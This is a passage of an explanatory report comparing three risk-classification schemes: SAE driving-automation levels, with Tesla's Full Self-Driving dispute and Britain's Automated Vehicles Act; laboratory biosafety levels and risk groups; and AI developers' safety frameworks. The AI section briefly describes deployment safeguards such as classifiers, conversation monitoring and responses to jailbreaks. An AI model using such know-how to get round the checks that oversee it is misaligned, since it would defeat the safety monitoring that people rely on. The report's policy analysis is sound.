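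There is better evidence that the levels confuse people, although they are not the only cause. *Levels of What?* (Novakazi, Johansson and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier survey in which people could tell the two ends of the scale apart but struggled with the middle. Novakazi and colleagues then let 20 drivers try a Level 2 and a Level 4 mode in traffic near San Francisco, with the automation simulated by a driver hidden in the back seat. About half of the participants' descriptions of the modes concerned what the driver had to do, how much attention they needed and who was in control. The rest concerned the vehicle and, least often, the traffic and roads. Most people may therefore find it natural to sort cars by the driver's role, as SAE does, even if its labels hide this.

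Specialists also misdescribe the levels. Novakazi and colleagues write that a Level 3 driver "remains in supervisory control", but SAE's definition frees that person from supervising. Kim and colleagues put lane-keeping assistance at Level 1, but SAE leaves it off the scale because it intervenes only momentarily. They seem to mean lane centring, which steers continuously. If researchers who study the scale's ambiguities make these mistakes, a legislator's assistant with an afternoon to prepare a briefing is likely to do worse.

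Marketing probably misleads the public more than SAE does. Kim and colleagues cite a survey in which 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car, before any Level 3 car was on sale there. They also cite a finding that four of ten commercial vehicles had "pilot" in the name of a Level 2 feature. The owner's manuals they checked, including those for Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise, did not mention the levels.

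### The Level 2 line in California

Confusion about the scale matters more when a law depends on it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles requires companies to get a permit before they test automated cars on public roads, to train their test drivers and to report crashes. The rules cover features at Level 3 and above, but not Level 2, which the state regards as driver assistance. But the manufacturer's intent decides the level, so a company has a good deal of control over whether the rules apply to it.

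In October 2020 Tesla gave a small group of customers a test version of software called Full Self-Driving, which could steer through city streets. Tesla's lawyers wrote to the DMV that it was a Level 2 feature because the driver had to supervise it at all times, and that they expected the finished city-streets feature to be Level 2 as well. In January 2021 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told investors that within the year Tesla's cars would be able to drive themselves more reliably than a human.

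In *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation, Does Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta Release Comply with Law?* (2021), the law professor William Widen and the engineer Philip Koopman disputed Tesla's classification of the software. They argued that it was "Level 3 or 4 capable" and that Tesla had avoided stricter oversight by classifying it as Level 2. If it did belong at Level 3 or 4, Tesla's use of customers as testers on public highways would have broken California law. Widen and Koopman wanted the states to classify the software by its real capabilities.

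Bryant Walker Smith, another law professor, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"* (Smith, 2021) distinguishes between a system's functional level, which is what its developer thinks it can do now, and its aspirational level, which is what the developer hopes it will eventually do. FSD was functionally Level 2, so Tesla's letter was partly right. But FSD's name, its "beta" label and the instructions to its testers showed that Tesla was developing an automated driving system and testing it on public roads.

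California's testing rules have to go by the level of automation a company is aiming for. Every car that companies test with a safety driver needs supervision, so if the rules went by how the cars currently function, they would all be at Level 2 and none would be covered. In 2016 Uber tested cars that it called self-driving in San Francisco without a permit, and Smith criticised it on the same grounds. At the time, Smith thought Tesla's Autopilot was different because Tesla did not call it self-driving and its customers were on the road mainly to get somewhere.

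SAE's text gives some support to both sides. It states that a Level 4 feature under test does not become Level 2 just because a safety driver supervises it, which favours Smith. (Smith says the edition of J3016 cited in California's rules is too old to contain this sentence.) But SAE defines the level by the design intent for production, and Tesla had told the state that the production version would be Level 2. Wendling's account also favours Tesla. She said that a car is not an automated driving system if it does all the driving "except sometimes it screws up", so that the person has to keep paying attention.

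The disagreement is hard to resolve because Tesla updates its software over the internet. J3016 refers to test vehicles and production vehicles, which could be assumed to be different cars when it was written. Tesla's customers, however, were running test software on production cars they had bought. Smith acknowledges that the line between testing and selling is becoming less clear.

Wendling also thought that legal liability and competitors would keep companies honest, but her example was a company that claims too high a level. In California, companies had an incentive to claim too low a level. A company with a Level 2 label needed no testing permit, and the driver stayed responsible for crashes. The label also did not stop Tesla from using the words "full self-driving" in its advertising.

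In January 2022 the DMV said it was reconsidering whether its testing rules should cover FSD. The case it brought that July was about advertising. The DMV accused Tesla of misleading customers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Tesla added "(Supervised)" to the FSD name in 2024. In December 2025 the DMV adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's marketing had been deceptive, and threatened to suspend its California sales licence for 30 days. It dropped the threat in February 2026, after Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing there. Whether FSD was really a Level 2 feature had little effect on the outcome.

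### Britain's alternative

Britain has left the decision to a regulator. The government asked the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, to design rules for automated vehicles. The commissions held three consultations and received 404 written responses. In the summary of their report, *Automated Vehicles* (2022), they write that they drew heavily on SAE's work but did not tie their recommendations to an SAE level.

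Their test is whether a vehicle can drive safely and legally "even if an individual is not monitoring" the vehicle, its surroundings or how it drives. Under their scheme, a company submits each feature to a government authority with evidence that it is safe. If the authority agrees, the feature is legally "self-driving". While the feature is on, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge", who cannot be prosecuted for dangerous driving or speeding. The company answers to the regulator for how the car drives.

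The user-in-charge may still have to take over, but only after a proper warning. The commissions wanted the warning to include vibration as well as sound and light, and to give the person enough time to understand the situation. Reviews of the research suggested that ten seconds might be enough, although the commissions found no clear evidence on this. They also wanted a backup if nobody responds, which at a minimum means stopping in the lane.

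This differs slightly from SAE's boundary between Levels 2 and 3. SAE expects a Level 3 user to notice an obvious failure, such as a broken suspension, even if the car gives no warning. The commissions rejected this kind of duty. They pointed out that even attentive drivers often cannot recover from a tyre blow-out, so it would be unreasonable to expect it of someone allowed to look away. A motorway feature that asks for help when traffic becomes too complicated but relies on the user to notice a blown tyre could therefore meet SAE's definition of Level 3 and still fail the British test.

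Parliament adopted much of this scheme in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Section 1 sets a two-part test for self-driving. The vehicle's maker must have designed or adapted it with the intention that a feature will let it travel autonomously, and it must be capable of doing so safely and legally. SAE also considers the maker's intention but does not require the capability. A vehicle travels autonomously if its own equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately. The word "immediately" leaves room for a user who responds to a warning some seconds later.

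The commissions left ministers to decide how safe is safe enough, because they considered it a political question. Some of the people they consulted would have accepted cars 5% to 10% safer than human drivers, since these would save lives from the start. Others wanted a much larger improvement, partly because the public does not tolerate deaths caused by bad driving. The Act requires principles that aim for at least the safety of careful and competent human drivers. This standard is higher than the average driver's, because the average includes people who are drunk or texting.

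The British approach costs more to run than SAE's, which needs only a statement from the manufacturer. Britain needs a regulator that can judge evidence about software, and "safely" will be difficult to measure. The government did not expect the full scheme to be in force until the second half of 2027, so nobody yet knows how well it works. A company could keep a very capable feature out of the scheme by selling it as driver assistance. But the commissions recommended making it an offence to describe an unauthorised feature as "self-driving", so a company in Tesla's position would have to give up that description if it wanted the lighter rules for driver assistance.

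### The case for keeping the scale

Wendling told SAE's interviewers that J3016 is "a convention" that could have been different, and that without the scale, critics would not have the language to argue about it. This is a fair point. Before 2014, an American official who mentioned Level 4 meant something different from what an SAE engineer means by it today. The British commissions declined to use the levels but still took the concepts of the dynamic driving task, the operational design domain and much else from SAE.

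Kim and colleagues defend SAE's levels in more detail, concluding that specialised terms make communication more efficient and that a clearly better scale is hard to devise. Problems with the alternatives support their view. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, uses three categories: assisted, automated and autonomous driving. Consumers would probably find these simpler, but "automated" and "autonomous" are easy to mix up. Other researchers tested new wording for SAE's levels and found no best term for Levels 2, 3 and 4, the ones that confuse people. The ten-level scale derived from Sheridan's work allows for more ways of sharing control but has also caused confusion.

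Kim and colleagues also found that policymakers use the levels to explain automation to the public, but turn to specific features and requirements when they write rules. If this is generally true, the scale's faults matter less, because few laws would depend on it. But the finding comes mainly from a three-hour workshop with seven experts at a conference in 2023. The participants, who lived in four European countries, split into groups representing consumers, carmakers and policymakers, so some of them may have been speaking for a profession that wasn't theirs. Two of the researchers work for the Dutch vehicle authority and BASt, so they have some knowledge of how officials work. California's testing rules, however, are a clear exception to the finding.

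In their paper, they also advise policymakers to be cautious about adopting SAE's scale, and recommend separating what a system can do, and where, from what the person has to do. For the public, they suggest a few named modes without numbers: manual driving, assisted driving, supervised automation and unsupervised automation. These names would tell drivers whether they have to watch the road, though "supervised automation" might sound more capable than "assisted driving" even where the driver's duties are the same.

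In September 2026, SAE moved closer to its critics' position by replacing the old names for the levels with short descriptions in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026). "Partial driving automation" is now driver support for steering and speed, "with continual driver supervision necessary". Level 4 is now automated driving "under defined conditions", with no need for a human to drive in order to reduce risk. SAE says it changed the wording to make the differences between levels easier to understand, and adds that the document is not a safety standard.

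The new descriptions include the driver's job, which the old names left out, so someone who buys a car with a Level 2 feature can now learn from the label that they have to keep watching the road. The phrase "defined conditions" at least prompts readers to ask what the conditions are. But SAE has kept the numbers, so an airport shuttle and a city robotaxi are both still Level 4.

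## Biosafety levels

Laboratory safety uses two scales with the same four numbers. Risk groups 1 to 4 classify organisms by the harm they can do. Biosafety levels 1 to 4 (BSL-1 to BSL-4) classify laboratories by their working practices, equipment and buildings. Many people came to assume that the numbers match, so that a risk group 3 bacterium always needs a BSL-3 laboratory. The World Health Organization (WHO) dropped both scales from its manual in 2020, partly to end this confusion, but the American authorities kept their levels. AI developers have since modeled their own safety levels on the biosafety levels.

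### What each scale measures

The table's descriptions of organisms come from HSE's *The Approved List of biological agents* (2026), the official British classification. The laboratory features come from ABSA International's *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021), a professional association's guide to the American manual. Britain calls the scale for organisms "hazard groups" and the scale for laboratories "containment levels".

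| Number | Risk group (the organism) | Biosafety level (the laboratory) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unlikely to cause human disease | Basic hygiene, gloves, training, clean surfaces |
| 2 | Can cause disease, but is unlikely to spread to the community, and treatment usually exists | Limited access, and a safety cabinet for work that may splash or create aerosols |
| 3 | Can cause severe disease and may spread, but treatment usually exists | Two sets of self-closing doors, air that flows inwards, and a cabinet for all work with live organisms |
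| 4 | Causes severe disease, is likely to spread, and usually has no treatment | Sealed rooms behind airlocks, air-supplied suits, and a shower on the way out |

An aerosol is a cloud of particles small enough to inhale. A biological safety cabinet is a ventilated enclosure that draws air away from the worker and filters it.

Both scales are ordinal in Stevens's sense, since the risk groups run from least to most dangerous and each biosafety level adds precautions to the one below. But risk group 3 doesn't necessarily correspond to biosafety level 3, because an organism's risk group doesn't depend on what anyone is doing with it. WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020) gives the example of a vial of blood containing Ebola virus, which poses no risk to laboratory staff until they come into contact with the blood.

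### From hazard classes to laboratory levels

The scales grew out of a long record of accidents. In 1949 the researcher S. Edward Sulkin found 222 viral infections caught in laboratories, 21 of them fatal, according to the history *From Biosafety to National Security* (2024). *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* reports that by 1976 another count had reached 3,921 infections of all kinds, about 4% of them fatal.

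The organism scale came first, in a 1969 US Public Health Service booklet that sorted pathogens into four classes by hazard and reached its fourth edition in 1974. The laboratory scale arose because biologists had learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, and nobody knew how dangerous the results might be. They debated the question at the Asilomar conference in California in 1975. A year later the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines with four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, which depended on the risk of the experiment. A separate scale, EK1 to EK3, covered biological containment, such as the use of host bacteria that survive poorly outside a laboratory.

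WHO published its first biosafety manual in 1983. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and NIH followed in 1984 with *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, which established BSL-1 to BSL-4 in the United States. The introduction to the 2007 edition describes containment and risk assessment as the principles of the first edition. The advice to judge each job separately is therefore as old as the American levels, although the numbered levels were easier to remember.

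Many people also applied WHO's risk groups internationally, against its advice, according to *Risk-based reboot for global lab biosafety standards*, a 2018 *Science* article by Kojima, Makison Booth and other scientists who were revising the WHO manual. WHO had told each country to classify organisms for its own conditions, because a disease that is common locally, or that local hospitals can treat, poses less danger there.

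### One organism, several risks

A worked example in WHO's manual follows a single organism through several procedures. The manual doesn't name the organism, but it spreads through the air, infects people in small doses and responds to treatment. The tests on sputum suggest something like tuberculosis, which British officials put in hazard group 3.

| Procedure | Chance of exposure or release | Consequence | Initial risk | Example of added protection | Remaining risk |
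|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic test on sputum after killing the organism | Unlikely | Negligible | Very low | None beyond the basics | Very low |
| Looking at a sputum smear under a microscope | Unlikely | Moderate | Low | None beyond the basics | Very low |
| Growing the organism on solid plates to test antibiotics | Possible | Moderate | Medium | Respirator | Low |
| Growing less than 50 millilitres to identify the strain | Likely | Moderate | High | Safety cabinet | Low to medium |
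| Growing more than 10 litres to infect animals through the air | Possible | Severe | High | Safety cabinet and respirator | Medium |

Someone who matched the numbers would send all five jobs to a BSL-3 laboratory. This would be a waste for the first job, because the organism is already dead. A standard BSL-3 laboratory might not be enough for the last job, which deliberately puts a large amount of a live pathogen into the air.

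An organism's risk group can itself be uncertain, as anthrax shows. Bickell points out in *Behind the Biohazard Sign* that some countries put the bacterium in risk group 2 and others in group 3. NIH's guidelines put it in group 2, and the British list puts it in group 3. Anthrax fits part of each British definition. It can kill, which suggests group 3, but it rarely passes from person to person, and both a vaccine and antibiotics exist, which suggests group 2. Because a risk group combines severity, spread and treatment in one number, two competent committees can disagree without either being wrong.

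Treating risk group numbers as biosafety levels could also leave staff with too little protection. CDC and NIH recommend BSL-2 for patient samples and small diagnostic cultures of anthrax, but BSL-3 for large quantities or for work that is likely to create aerosols. An American researcher who took anthrax's "risk group 2" classification to mean "BSL-2" would be underprotected when growing the bacteria in bulk.

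British regulations match containment levels to hazard groups by default, so employers should handle hazard group 2 organisms at containment level 2, and so on up the scale. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) allows exceptions for some group 3 organisms that don't normally infect people through the air, which it marks with an asterisk on its list. Staff working with these organisms can leave out some of the physical measures for level 3, mainly those against airborne infection, but must keep its standards of training and supervision. HSE warns that this does not turn the job into level 2 work. The default is reasonable as long as people know about the exceptions, but it means that people who match the numbers are often following the law.

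### What WHO changed in 2020

In the foreword to the fourth edition of its laboratory biosafety manual, WHO wrote that its earlier classifications had led to "the misconception" that an organism's risk group corresponds directly to a laboratory's biosafety level. The new edition uses a five-step process instead. Staff gather information about the organism, the procedure, the equipment and the people doing the work. They estimate how likely an exposure or release is and how bad it would be, and decide whether that risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they choose a strategy for reducing it, select specific measures, and review the result whenever the work changes.

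The measures come in three sets:

- **Core requirements** apply to all work with biological agents. They include good technique, training, protective clothing, safe waste disposal and plans for emergencies. WHO expects them to be enough for most clinical and diagnostic work.
- **Heightened control measures** deal with whatever makes a particular job riskier. If a procedure creates aerosols, for example, the laboratory needs something that captures aerosols.
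- **Maximum containment measures** are for very rare work that could be catastrophic, such as growing a pathogen that no longer exists in nature. Few laboratories in the world can provide them, and WHO wants international experts to consider each case.

The middle set differs most from the old scheme. BSL-3 features come as a package, so a laboratory that needs one has to pay for all of them. Under the new manual, a laboratory could add a cabinet and respirators without rebuilding its ventilation. Kojima and colleagues describe the intended result as "more continuous" than separate levels.

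Cost was one of Kojima and colleagues' main reasons. Many laboratories in poorer countries try to get high-containment buildings that they can't afford to run without outside donors, and the running costs can take money from everyday work. They also suspect that handling organisms such as Ebola only in high containment, whatever the procedure, led countries to build too many of these laboratories. Bickell cites a count of about 69 BSL-4 laboratories in operation, under construction or planned in 23 countries by 2022. This does not show that the scale was responsible, because the anthrax letters of 2001, the SARS outbreak and national prestige also gave governments reasons to build.

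Technology had also changed since the 1980s, when diagnosing an infection often meant growing the organism. Laboratories can now use polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies and detects the organism's genetic material, so staff handle far fewer live pathogens. Rules that consider only the organism require the same precautions for both methods, even though PCR is safer.

WHO's other main reason was human error. A review of recent laboratory infections found that mistakes such as misusing protective equipment, not engineering failures, caused most of them. Kojima and colleagues conclude that a laboratory is "only as good as its least competent worker". The finding is a good argument for more training, but a weaker one for less engineering. If cabinets and ventilation work well, human error will cause most of the remaining infections, however many the equipment prevents.

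People soon translated the new categories back into the old ones. ABSA International explained in its *Summary of Changes to the World Health Organization Laboratory Biosafety Manual* (2022) that the topics formerly under BSL-2 and BSL-3 now came under heightened control, and those under BSL-4 under maximum containment. A paper on scrub typhus, *Biosafety and biosecurity requirements for Orientia spp. diagnosis and research*, describes the three sets of measures as "three levels of biocontainment". This is understandable because the sets run from less to more protection, and readers had to compare them with the rules they already followed. But readers who treat heightened control as a level miss the main improvement, which is that laboratories can choose their own combination of measures.

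### Why the American manual kept its levels

*Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, which CDC and NIH published in 2020, keeps the same four levels but has a more detailed, six-step process for assessing risk. Its foreword gives the core principle as "protocol-driven risk assessment", which means assessing the risks of each planned procedure. The book also states that no single document could cover every combination of risks and precautions.

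This is close to WHO's position, and some of the same people worked on both manuals. Paul Meechan, who signed the foreword to the American manual, also reviewed WHO's fourth edition while at CDC. The two manuals therefore differ more in format than in their view of risk.

The foreword does not explain why the levels stayed. One likely reason is that other American rules depend on them. According to a comparison table published by NIH (2026), its current guidelines require laboratories to immediately report overt exposures at BSL-2, and both overt and potential exposures at BSL-3 and BSL-4. Without levels, NIH would need another way to define which incidents laboratories must report immediately. American laboratories also have less to gain from WHO's change than those in poorer countries, because many already have the buildings the levels require.

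The editors describe the manual as advisory and "not intended to be a regulatory document", but admit that some people use it as one. NIH's separate guidelines on genetic engineering are binding on the institutions it funds. NIH's *Request for Comment* (August 2026) proposed replacing them with a policy covering all biohazards, including natural pathogens. The draft describes risk groups and biosafety levels as "related but not equivalent" and requires a risk assessment before any research starts.

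NIH also asked whether risk groups are still a useful baseline, particularly for genetically modified organisms, or whether the biosafety levels in the American manual would work better. Most people remember WHO's reform for ending the levels, so dropping risk groups would be the reverse. It would still remove the main source of confusion, because people could no longer match the numbers on the two scales.

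Genetic engineering is a particular problem for risk groups because a new organism may have no obvious parent whose risk group it can take. The draft tells researchers to consider the highest risk group among the sources of the organism's genetic material, how much each source contributed, and what the combined sequences might do. They should assume at first that each sequence works as it did in its original host. Lingenfelter (2026) writes in *One Risk Architecture, Not One Giant Rulebook* that "biology changes faster than categories do".

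Even a natural organism can change groups. In March 2026 HSE moved SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, to hazard group 2. Its reasons are in a separate guidance note, but the change may reflect vaccines and treatments, which the group definitions consider along with the disease itself. Coronaviruses that are new to science stay in group 3.

### When the level becomes the argument

The best-known dispute over a biosafety level concerned bird flu. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 virus to spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. Much of the controversy was about whether journals should publish the work, but the debate about laboratory safety was largely about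 whether BSL-3 was enough.

Critics wanted BSL-4 because an escape could start a pandemic. Supporters answered that the teams had worked at BSL-3 with extra precautions, and that few flu researchers had access to a BSL-4 laboratory. Two governments with access to the same evidence also disagreed. Canada's public health agency decided in 2012 that such work needed its highest containment level, while NIH decided in 2013 that BSL-3 was sufficient with a list of enhancements.

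The labels BSL-3 and BSL-4 made the two positions look further apart than they were. Fouchier's team had done its experiments inside sealed cabinets and isolators under negative pressure, and some BSL-4 laboratories use such cabinets instead of suits. A politician who heard only "BSL-3" would not have known this. Knowing the biosafety level was also not enough to judge whether the results in ferrets applied to people, or whether the knowledge was worth the risk of an accident. NIH's draft would move the detailed requirements for risk group 3 flu viruses into supporting materials, so readers of the policy itself would see even less of this detail.

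A less prominent dispute concerns the bacteria that cause scrub typhus and murine typhus. American guidance recommends BSL-2 for tests that don't involve growing scrub typhus bacteria, and BSL-3 for all other handling of infectious material. *Laboratory-acquired Scrub Typhus and Murine Typhus Infections* uses the record of past infections to argue that staff could safely start small cultures in a cabinet in a BSL-2 laboratory, using risk group 3 protective equipment and practices where necessary. The other scrub typhus paper goes further and argues for moving the bacteria to risk group 2.

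The second proposal shows how the scales can distort an argument. The researchers mainly object to the rules for particular procedures. But if regulators tie the laboratory to the organism's group, the obvious way to get a cheaper laboratory is to argue that the organism is less dangerous. If that argument succeeded, regulators would relax the rules for every procedure with the organism, including the risky ones, unless someone assessed those separately.

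### Fixed levels or case-by-case judgement

Levels are easy to teach and inspect. An inspector visiting a BSL-3 laboratory can check for two sets of self-closing doors, a hands-free sink near the exit and a yearly test of the facility. A new employee who has worked at BSL-3 elsewhere in the country already knows the basic rules. Levels also help when time is short, because a laboratory with an unfamiliar virus can start at a high level and relax its precautions later.

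*An 8-step procedure-specific risk framework enables reproducible biosafety level assignment* notes that rigidly matching organisms to biosafety levels can overprotect or underprotect staff. For instance, sealed cultures of tuberculosis bacteria pose a very different danger from concentrated ones that someone is breaking up with sound waves. The proposed framework still assigns a biosafety level, but bases it on the procedure. That seems a sensible compromise, since staff can use the level to decide what to do without treating it as a description of the organism.

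But risk assessment takes expertise, and the evidence it needs is often missing. *The Biosafety Research Road Map*, a project involving WHO, reports gaps in the evidence for common safety practices. WHO's example table shows how much depends on judgement. It rates an exposure as "likely" when staff grow less than 50 millilitres of the organism, but only "possible" when they grow more than 10 litres and infect animals through the air. This seems backwards, because the manual says elsewhere that larger volumes and aerosols make an exposure more likely. The table does not explain the ratings.

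Institutions also have an interest in how their risk assessments turn out. Within any national rules, WHO lets each organisation decide how much risk is acceptable given its situation and resources. It warns them not to accept more risk just to avoid paying for protection, but an outsider would find it hard to prove that an organisation had done so. WHO also lists inadequate or ignored risk assessments among the human errors it blames for past infections, so a system that relies more on assessments could fail in the same way.

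NIH's draft policy deals with this partly by making it harder to lower protection than to raise it. Each institution's mandatory local biosafety committee could always require more containment. It could approve less containment on its own for risk group 2 organisms, but would need NIH's permission for groups 3 and 4 unless NIH had already approved that kind of work. At present, committees need NIH's approval to lower containment for any project. ABSA International (2026) had asked NIH for a "unified, risk-based approach" with fewer duplicate rules, and the draft partly does this while keeping a check on the most dangerous work.

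Small laboratories in poor countries are the hardest case, and they are the ones WHO most wanted to help. They save the most by avoiding an unnecessary BSL-3 building, but they are also likely to have the fewest people who can assess a risk properly. WHO's answer is that core requirements cover most diagnostic work, so these laboratories should rarely face a difficult assessment. Most difficult assessments fall to research laboratories, which have more expertise but also more reason to conclude that a cheaper room is enough.

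## AI developers' safety levels and capability thresholds

In September 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which it described as loosely modelled on US biosafety levels. WHO had dropped its own biosafety levels three years earlier. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Each framework states which dangerous abilities in a model would make the company add safeguards. The companies wrote these frameworks voluntarily, but governments have since based rules on them, so the way a company classifies its own models now affects what officials can demand of it.

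### What each company ranks

Anthropic's 2023 policy ranked models by their risk of catastrophe, using AI Safety Levels (ASL). A chess program was ASL-1 because it posed no meaningful risk. The chatbots of 2023 were ASL-2 because they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but provided little information about making weapons that a search engine would not. An ASL-3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show some ability to act on its own.

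The same ASL numbers also referred to safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, describes ASLs simply as the original policy's name for the required mitigations. "ASL-3" could therefore mean either a dangerous model or the protections for one. Biologists use separate terms, with risk groups for pathogens and biosafety levels for protections. Anthropic separated the two meanings in October 2024. Since then, "capability thresholds" have described what a model can do, and the ASL Standards have been "a set of technical and operational measures" (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, 2025).

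The ASLs have since become less prominent, so officials who think of Anthropic's policy as a series of safety levels have an earlier version in mind. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, the ASLs appear in an appendix called "Notes on ASLs". The main text consists of recommendations for the whole industry, a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of the company's goals, and rules for periodic Risk Reports.

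OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) ranks models by their abilities rather than their safeguards. It sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. The company's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High capability as an ability that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as one that could open "unprecedented new pathways" to it. In biology, for example, a model reaches High if it gives real help to a novice making a known weapon.

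The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had four risk levels, from Low to Critical, and included persuasion as a category. OpenAI now handles persuasion through other rules instead, such as limits on political campaigning with its products. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025. Neither company had discovered a new fact about persuasion that would explain the difference. A policymaker who used one of these frameworks as a list of AI's serious dangers would therefore get a different list depending on the company.

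Google DeepMind also ranks models' abilities. Its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) describes Critical Capability Levels as points at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds protections. The company has added a second kind of level in some areas, the Tracked Capability Level, according to a blog post updated in April 2026 (Google DeepMind, 2025). OpenAI's framework had used the word "tracked" for a year by then.

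| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| What the levels rank | Safeguards, with separate thresholds for abilities | A model's ability in each of three categories | A model's ability in each area of risk |
| What triggers a step up | A finding that a threshold has been met, or that the company cannot rule it out | Tests and expert judgement that a model is High or Critical | Tests meant to give early warning of a critical level |
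| What follows | Stronger safeguards, and an account in a Risk Report | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | A response plan, with more security and limits on use |
| Who decides | Anthropic, with some outside review | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Google's internal committees |

All three companies judge themselves, though Anthropic goes furthest in allowing outside review. According to its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026), its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose its board, has been able to request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers since April 2026. The newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the Tracked Capability Levels and a stricter security standard but calls the new governance section "thin" because the company still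 relies on internal judgement.

### The biosafety analogy, premise by premise

Biosafety levels depend on staff knowing what they are handling. A laboratory can look up the organism before a tuberculosis sample arrives, but an AI developer has to train a new model before finding out what it can do, and a weak test will make the model seem safer than it is. In October 2024 Anthropic listed several ways it had fallen short of its own policy in the first year. Some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as asking it to reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts.

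Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic meant its tests to give a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) short of the dangerous level. But Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this margin, and that its techniques could not predict abilities with the confidence needed. It relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

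But biologists have also faced unknown organisms. NIH's 1976 rules for spliced DNA required researchers to judge an experiment by its ingredients and choose precautions beforehand. Those rules are a better precedent for AI than the modern list of pathogens.

Pathogens also change more slowly than AI models. HSE decided to move the virus behind COVID-19 down a group six years after the pandemic began. Anthropic first planned to test its models every three months, then extended the interval to six because the tests were rushed. A model can also gain abilities without retraining when someone connects it to new tools or lets it use more computation on each answer, so its level can become out of date.

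The premise that fails most clearly is containment. The purpose of a BSL-3 laboratory is to keep the organism in, whereas the purpose of building a commercial model is usually to let the public use it. Anthropic split ASL-3 into two standards for this reason. The Security Standard protects the model's weights from thieves, much as locks and access rules protect a laboratory. The Deployment Standard has no real counterpart in a laboratory. Anthropic's plan for it in 2024 had four layers:

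1. Checks on who gets special access.
2. Programs that block dangerous questions and answers as they appear.
3. Slower monitoring of conversations afterwards.
4. A rapid response to new "jailbreaks", the tricks people use to get round safeguards.

Someone who hears "level 3" and pictures a sealed room will misunderstand ASL-3, because the first ASL-3 model was on general sale. A pharmacist who sells medicines but watches for suspicious purchases would be a closer comparison. The analogy fails for open-weight models, which a developer cannot recall or monitor.

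AI safety levels also differ from biosafety levels in who writes them. Public agencies wrote the biosafety levels after decades of recorded infections, and laboratories cannot rewrite them. AI companies write their own levels, using forecasts of attacks that mostly have not happened. An American laboratory needs NIH's approval for some reductions in protection, whereas Anthropic can reduce its requirements by publishing a new version of its policy.

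The analogy is right about one important thing, that people should decide on safeguards before the hazard arrives. A company with a finished model and a competitor about to release its own has a strong incentive to decide that its existing safeguards are good enough. Setting the requirements months earlier removes some of that pressure and gives engineers time to prepare. Anthropic published its plans for ASL-3 seven months before it needed them.

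Biosafety also has a rule for when the required safeguards don't exist. Scientists do not grow Ebola in a country that has no BSL-4 laboratory. Anthropic adopted a similar rule in 2023, when it promised to pause training and release if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before reaching the next level. This was the most demanding part of the analogy, and Anthropic dropped it less than two and a half years later.

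### From company policy to public rule

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, developed the concept of a responsible scaling policy in 2023, when it was called ARC Evals, and advised Anthropic on the first one. A month later the British government invited AI companies to publish their safety policies ahead of the Bletchley summit. The government's own guidance, *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, listed "responsible capability scaling" first among nine practices.

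Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the policy to ministers and other guests at the summit that November. He argued that developers can predict that a larger model will be more capable in general, but not when it will gain a particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. He therefore thought it made little sense for governments to ban a model for abilities it might never have, but they could ask developers to test for those abilities regularly and commit to a response if they appeared. He presented Anthropic's policy as a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it.

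At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks that set thresholds at which a model's risks would be "intolerable" without mitigation, and to explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds. If they could not, they would not develop or deploy the model at all. The companies chose the thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate".

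METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later reviewed the resulting policies, which twelve companies had by then. All twelve described how they would update their policy, but only eight (all except Naver, Cohere, Amazon and xAI) set conditions for halting development. Seven covered how to draw out a model's full abilities during testing, without which a threshold means little. The Seoul commitments were therefore quite effective at getting companies to publish frameworks, but less effective at getting them to include these more difficult parts.

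The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, developers of models with systemic risk should define "systemic risk tiers" in terms of measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. California's SB 53, signed two months later, also allows large developers to use tiers in the thresholds they must publish.

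| Idea | Anthropic, 2023 | Seoul commitments, 2024 | EU Code of Practice, 2025 | SB 53, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
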